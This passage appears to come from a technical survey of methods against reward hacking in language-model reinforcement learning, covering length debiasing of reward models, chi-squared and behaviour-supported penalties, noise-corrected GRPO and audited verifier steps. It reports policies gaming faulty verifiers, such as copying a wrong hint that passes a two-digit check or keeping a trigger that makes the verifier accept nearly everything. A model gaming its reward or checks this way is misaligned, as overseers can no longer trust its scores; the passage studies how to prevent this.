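*ODIN* (2024) removes length while training the reward model. The model has two output layers on top of the same network, one for quality and one for length, and it learns to predict human preferences from their sum. An additional loss,

|correlation of the quality score with length| − (correlation of the length score with length),

pushes length information into the second output. Developers then discard that output and train the policy on the quality score alone.

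This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. The language model that judged the results might also favor long answers, so the researchers compared policies at equal response lengths. ODIN gave better results than the standard reward model, even when the standard model had more tuning. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token also helped, but less. A stronger KL penalty limited length but kept the policy close to its starting quality. Tighter PPO clipping gained about 2.5 points.

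Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training. They average its internal activations on long correct answers and on short correct answers, and take the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then replace each activation vector h with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part along that direction. This reduced both the preference for long answers in an older model and the opposite preference in newer ones. It also worked for expressions of uncertainty and for answer position, without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. Sycophancy and preferences for a particular model's writing style resisted this correction.

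Both methods require developers to know which feature to remove. They also don't supply the missing judgment of quality. Where the reward model is guessing, removing the effect of length still leaves the policy optimizing for other style preferences and arbitrary differences in score.

### Stronger penalties on rare responses

A KL penalty lets a response's probability grow exponentially with its score. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a penalty based on chi-squared divergence for methods that train directly on preferences, like DPO. This divergence is the average squared ratio π/π_ref under the reference policy, minus 1. If we subtract β/2 times the divergence from the average score, the best policy satisfies

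π(y)/π_ref(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio now grows only linearly with the score. For small changes, this penalty has the same strength as a KL penalty with the same β, so we can compare them on two earlier examples with β = 0.04:

| Overrated responses | Share at the start | Share with KL penalty | Share with chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
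| Worthless, score 1 point above the others | 0.01% | Nearly 100% | 0.26% |
| Long answers, score 0.53 above short ones | 10% | Over 99.99% | 100% |

The chi-squared penalty is very effective against rare errors, but in this example it doesn't prevent a common style from taking over. The paper's guarantee for the penalty, a bound on lost reward, is also weak if the data barely cover good responses, because its main terms depend on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

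Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), a method by Dai and colleagues, steers the policy away from unfamiliar responses directly. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a value function, which estimates the reward that will follow from writing a given token. BSPO sets this value to the lowest possible level for tokens that the reward model's data doesn't support and calculates it as usual for the rest. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point, which a KL penalty would discourage, as long as it stays within that data.

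In experiments where a stronger reward model provided the true reward, BSPO prevented overoptimization better than the methods it was compared with. The theory treats a token as unsupported only if its probability is exactly zero. Language models give every token some probability, so an implementation needs a cutoff. A strict cutoff may exclude good responses that the data lack.

### Correcting for known error rates

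If errors are random and developers know how often they occur, they can correct the average reward. Let ρ⁺ be the rate of accepting wrong responses and ρ⁻ the rate of rejecting correct ones, so that J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. A response with true reward r* then receives an average reward of

ρ⁺ + J · r*.

Subtracting ρ⁺ and dividing by J recovers r* on average, so the corrected reward is

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺)/J.

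With ρ⁺ = 0.4 and ρ⁻ = 0.5, J is 0.1. An accepted response gets a corrected reward of 6 and a rejected one gets −4. Correct responses average 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, as they should, but each individual reward is far from its true value. The variance of the error grows as 1/J². At J = 0 the formula divides by zero, and no correction is possible because correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward.

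Estimating J also becomes harder. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that an estimate is within a fraction δ of the true J, with probability at least 1 − η, if developers label at least

2 log(4/η) / (δ²J²)

correct responses and the same number of wrong ones. For an error of at most 20% with 95% confidence, this gives:

| J | Corrected reward gap between accepted and rejected | Labels needed of each kind |
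|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 880 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.2 million |

These numbers are sufficient but may not all be necessary. With too few labels near J = 0, the estimate may have the wrong sign, and the correction would then reward wrong answers.

As El Mansouri and colleagues point out, GRPO's standardization cancels this correction too. They therefore either leave out the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. They trained small models on school mathematics with random flips, using the version without division:

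| J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every case but recovered less than half of the loss at J = 0.1. Dividing by J enlarges the signal and the noise equally, so it adds no information about which responses are correct. It helps partly because noise weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty, and the division restores the balance. Gupta and Joshi add that these runs had no clipping and that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

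With real reward models, the gains on mathematics ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points without the division. On code, where J was about 0.24, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. The researchers estimated the error rates by altering numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to recognize than these inserted errors, so the true J during training could be lower.

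One comparison suggests that random variation between runs was large. El Mansouri and colleagues' argument implies that correcting only the average reward should leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. Yet with one reward model, this version reached 72.8%, while uncorrected GRPO reached 76.5%. The researchers take the drop as evidence that the correction also needs their adjusted standard deviation. But if the two versions are mathematically equivalent, the 3.7-point difference is due to chance, and it is larger than several of the reported gains.

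Cai and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only the rate of wrong rejections. One weighting with this property gives accepted responses a weight of ρ⁻ and rejected ones −(1 − ρ⁻). The average weight is then

- (1 − ρ⁻)ρ⁻ − ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) = 0 for correct responses,
- ρ⁺ρ⁻ − (1 − ρ⁺)(1 − ρ⁻) = −J for wrong ones.

This correction doesn't divide by J, so its weights stay small and the average update shrinks as J approaches zero. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a verifier's wrong rejections depended on answer format. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed on wrong labels taken from the policy's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

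Dividing rewards by a separate J for each region would not solve the problem. It would multiply rewards by 20 on prompts with J = 0.05, so the noisiest region would dominate the updates. If prompts in all regions train the same skill and the noise is similar, the most efficient weighting instead multiplies raw rewards by J.

### Adding correct rewards

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a correct verifier replaces the faulty one on some training steps. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the correct verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough for the policy to keep improving. For an error that had caused a collapse, occasional correct steps only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required the correct verifier on every second step.

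The faulty verifier's steps between the correct ones explain the difference. At a plateau, the faulty verifier accepts almost everything, so its steps produce few updates and the correct steps determine the direction. Before a collapse, it still rewards a harmful way of answering, which the correct steps have to undo. In most cases, the rescued policy reasoned correctly but kept using the trigger, so the faulty verifier's false-acceptance rate still rose to nearly 100%.

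Moya and colleagues use correct labels for only some accepted responses. Their method calculates the update that would make the audited wrong responses less likely, then removes the part that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct response, then

acceptance rate = share of correct responses + share of accepted errors.

The correction doesn't change the left side, so any reduction it makes in accepted errors becomes an equal increase in correct responses.

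They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a digit-replacement task. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those digits. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The small drop from auditing fewer responses is plausible because copying the hint is one behavior, so discouraging it on audited responses also discourages it on the others. Unrelated bugs in different programs would probably require more audits.

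Which problems get correct labels also matters. In a study of majority-vote training cited by Gupta and Joshi, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Leaving guessed prompts out

Leaving a prompt out removes both the noise and any information in its scores. If the errors are fresh noise, no information is lost when J is zero, but when J is slightly positive, the scores still point in the right direction on average and a long run could learn from them. The case for leaving prompts out is stronger when the errors are repeatable, because even a fairly accurate scorer may then do more harm than good.

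The drawback of excluding prompts is that the policy can improve on them only through what it learns from other prompts. As in the two-region example, training on those other prompts can also make its answers to the excluded ones worse if the regions need conflicting skills. Excluding the prompts doesn't prevent this decline, and the decline wouldn't show up in the training reward, so developers who exclude a region still need a small set of correctly labeled test problems from it.

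If the reward model is guessing about a kind of response, developers can't fix this by excluding prompts, because the policy may produce that kind of response to any prompt. They need a penalty such as BSPO's or a scorer that can judge such responses.
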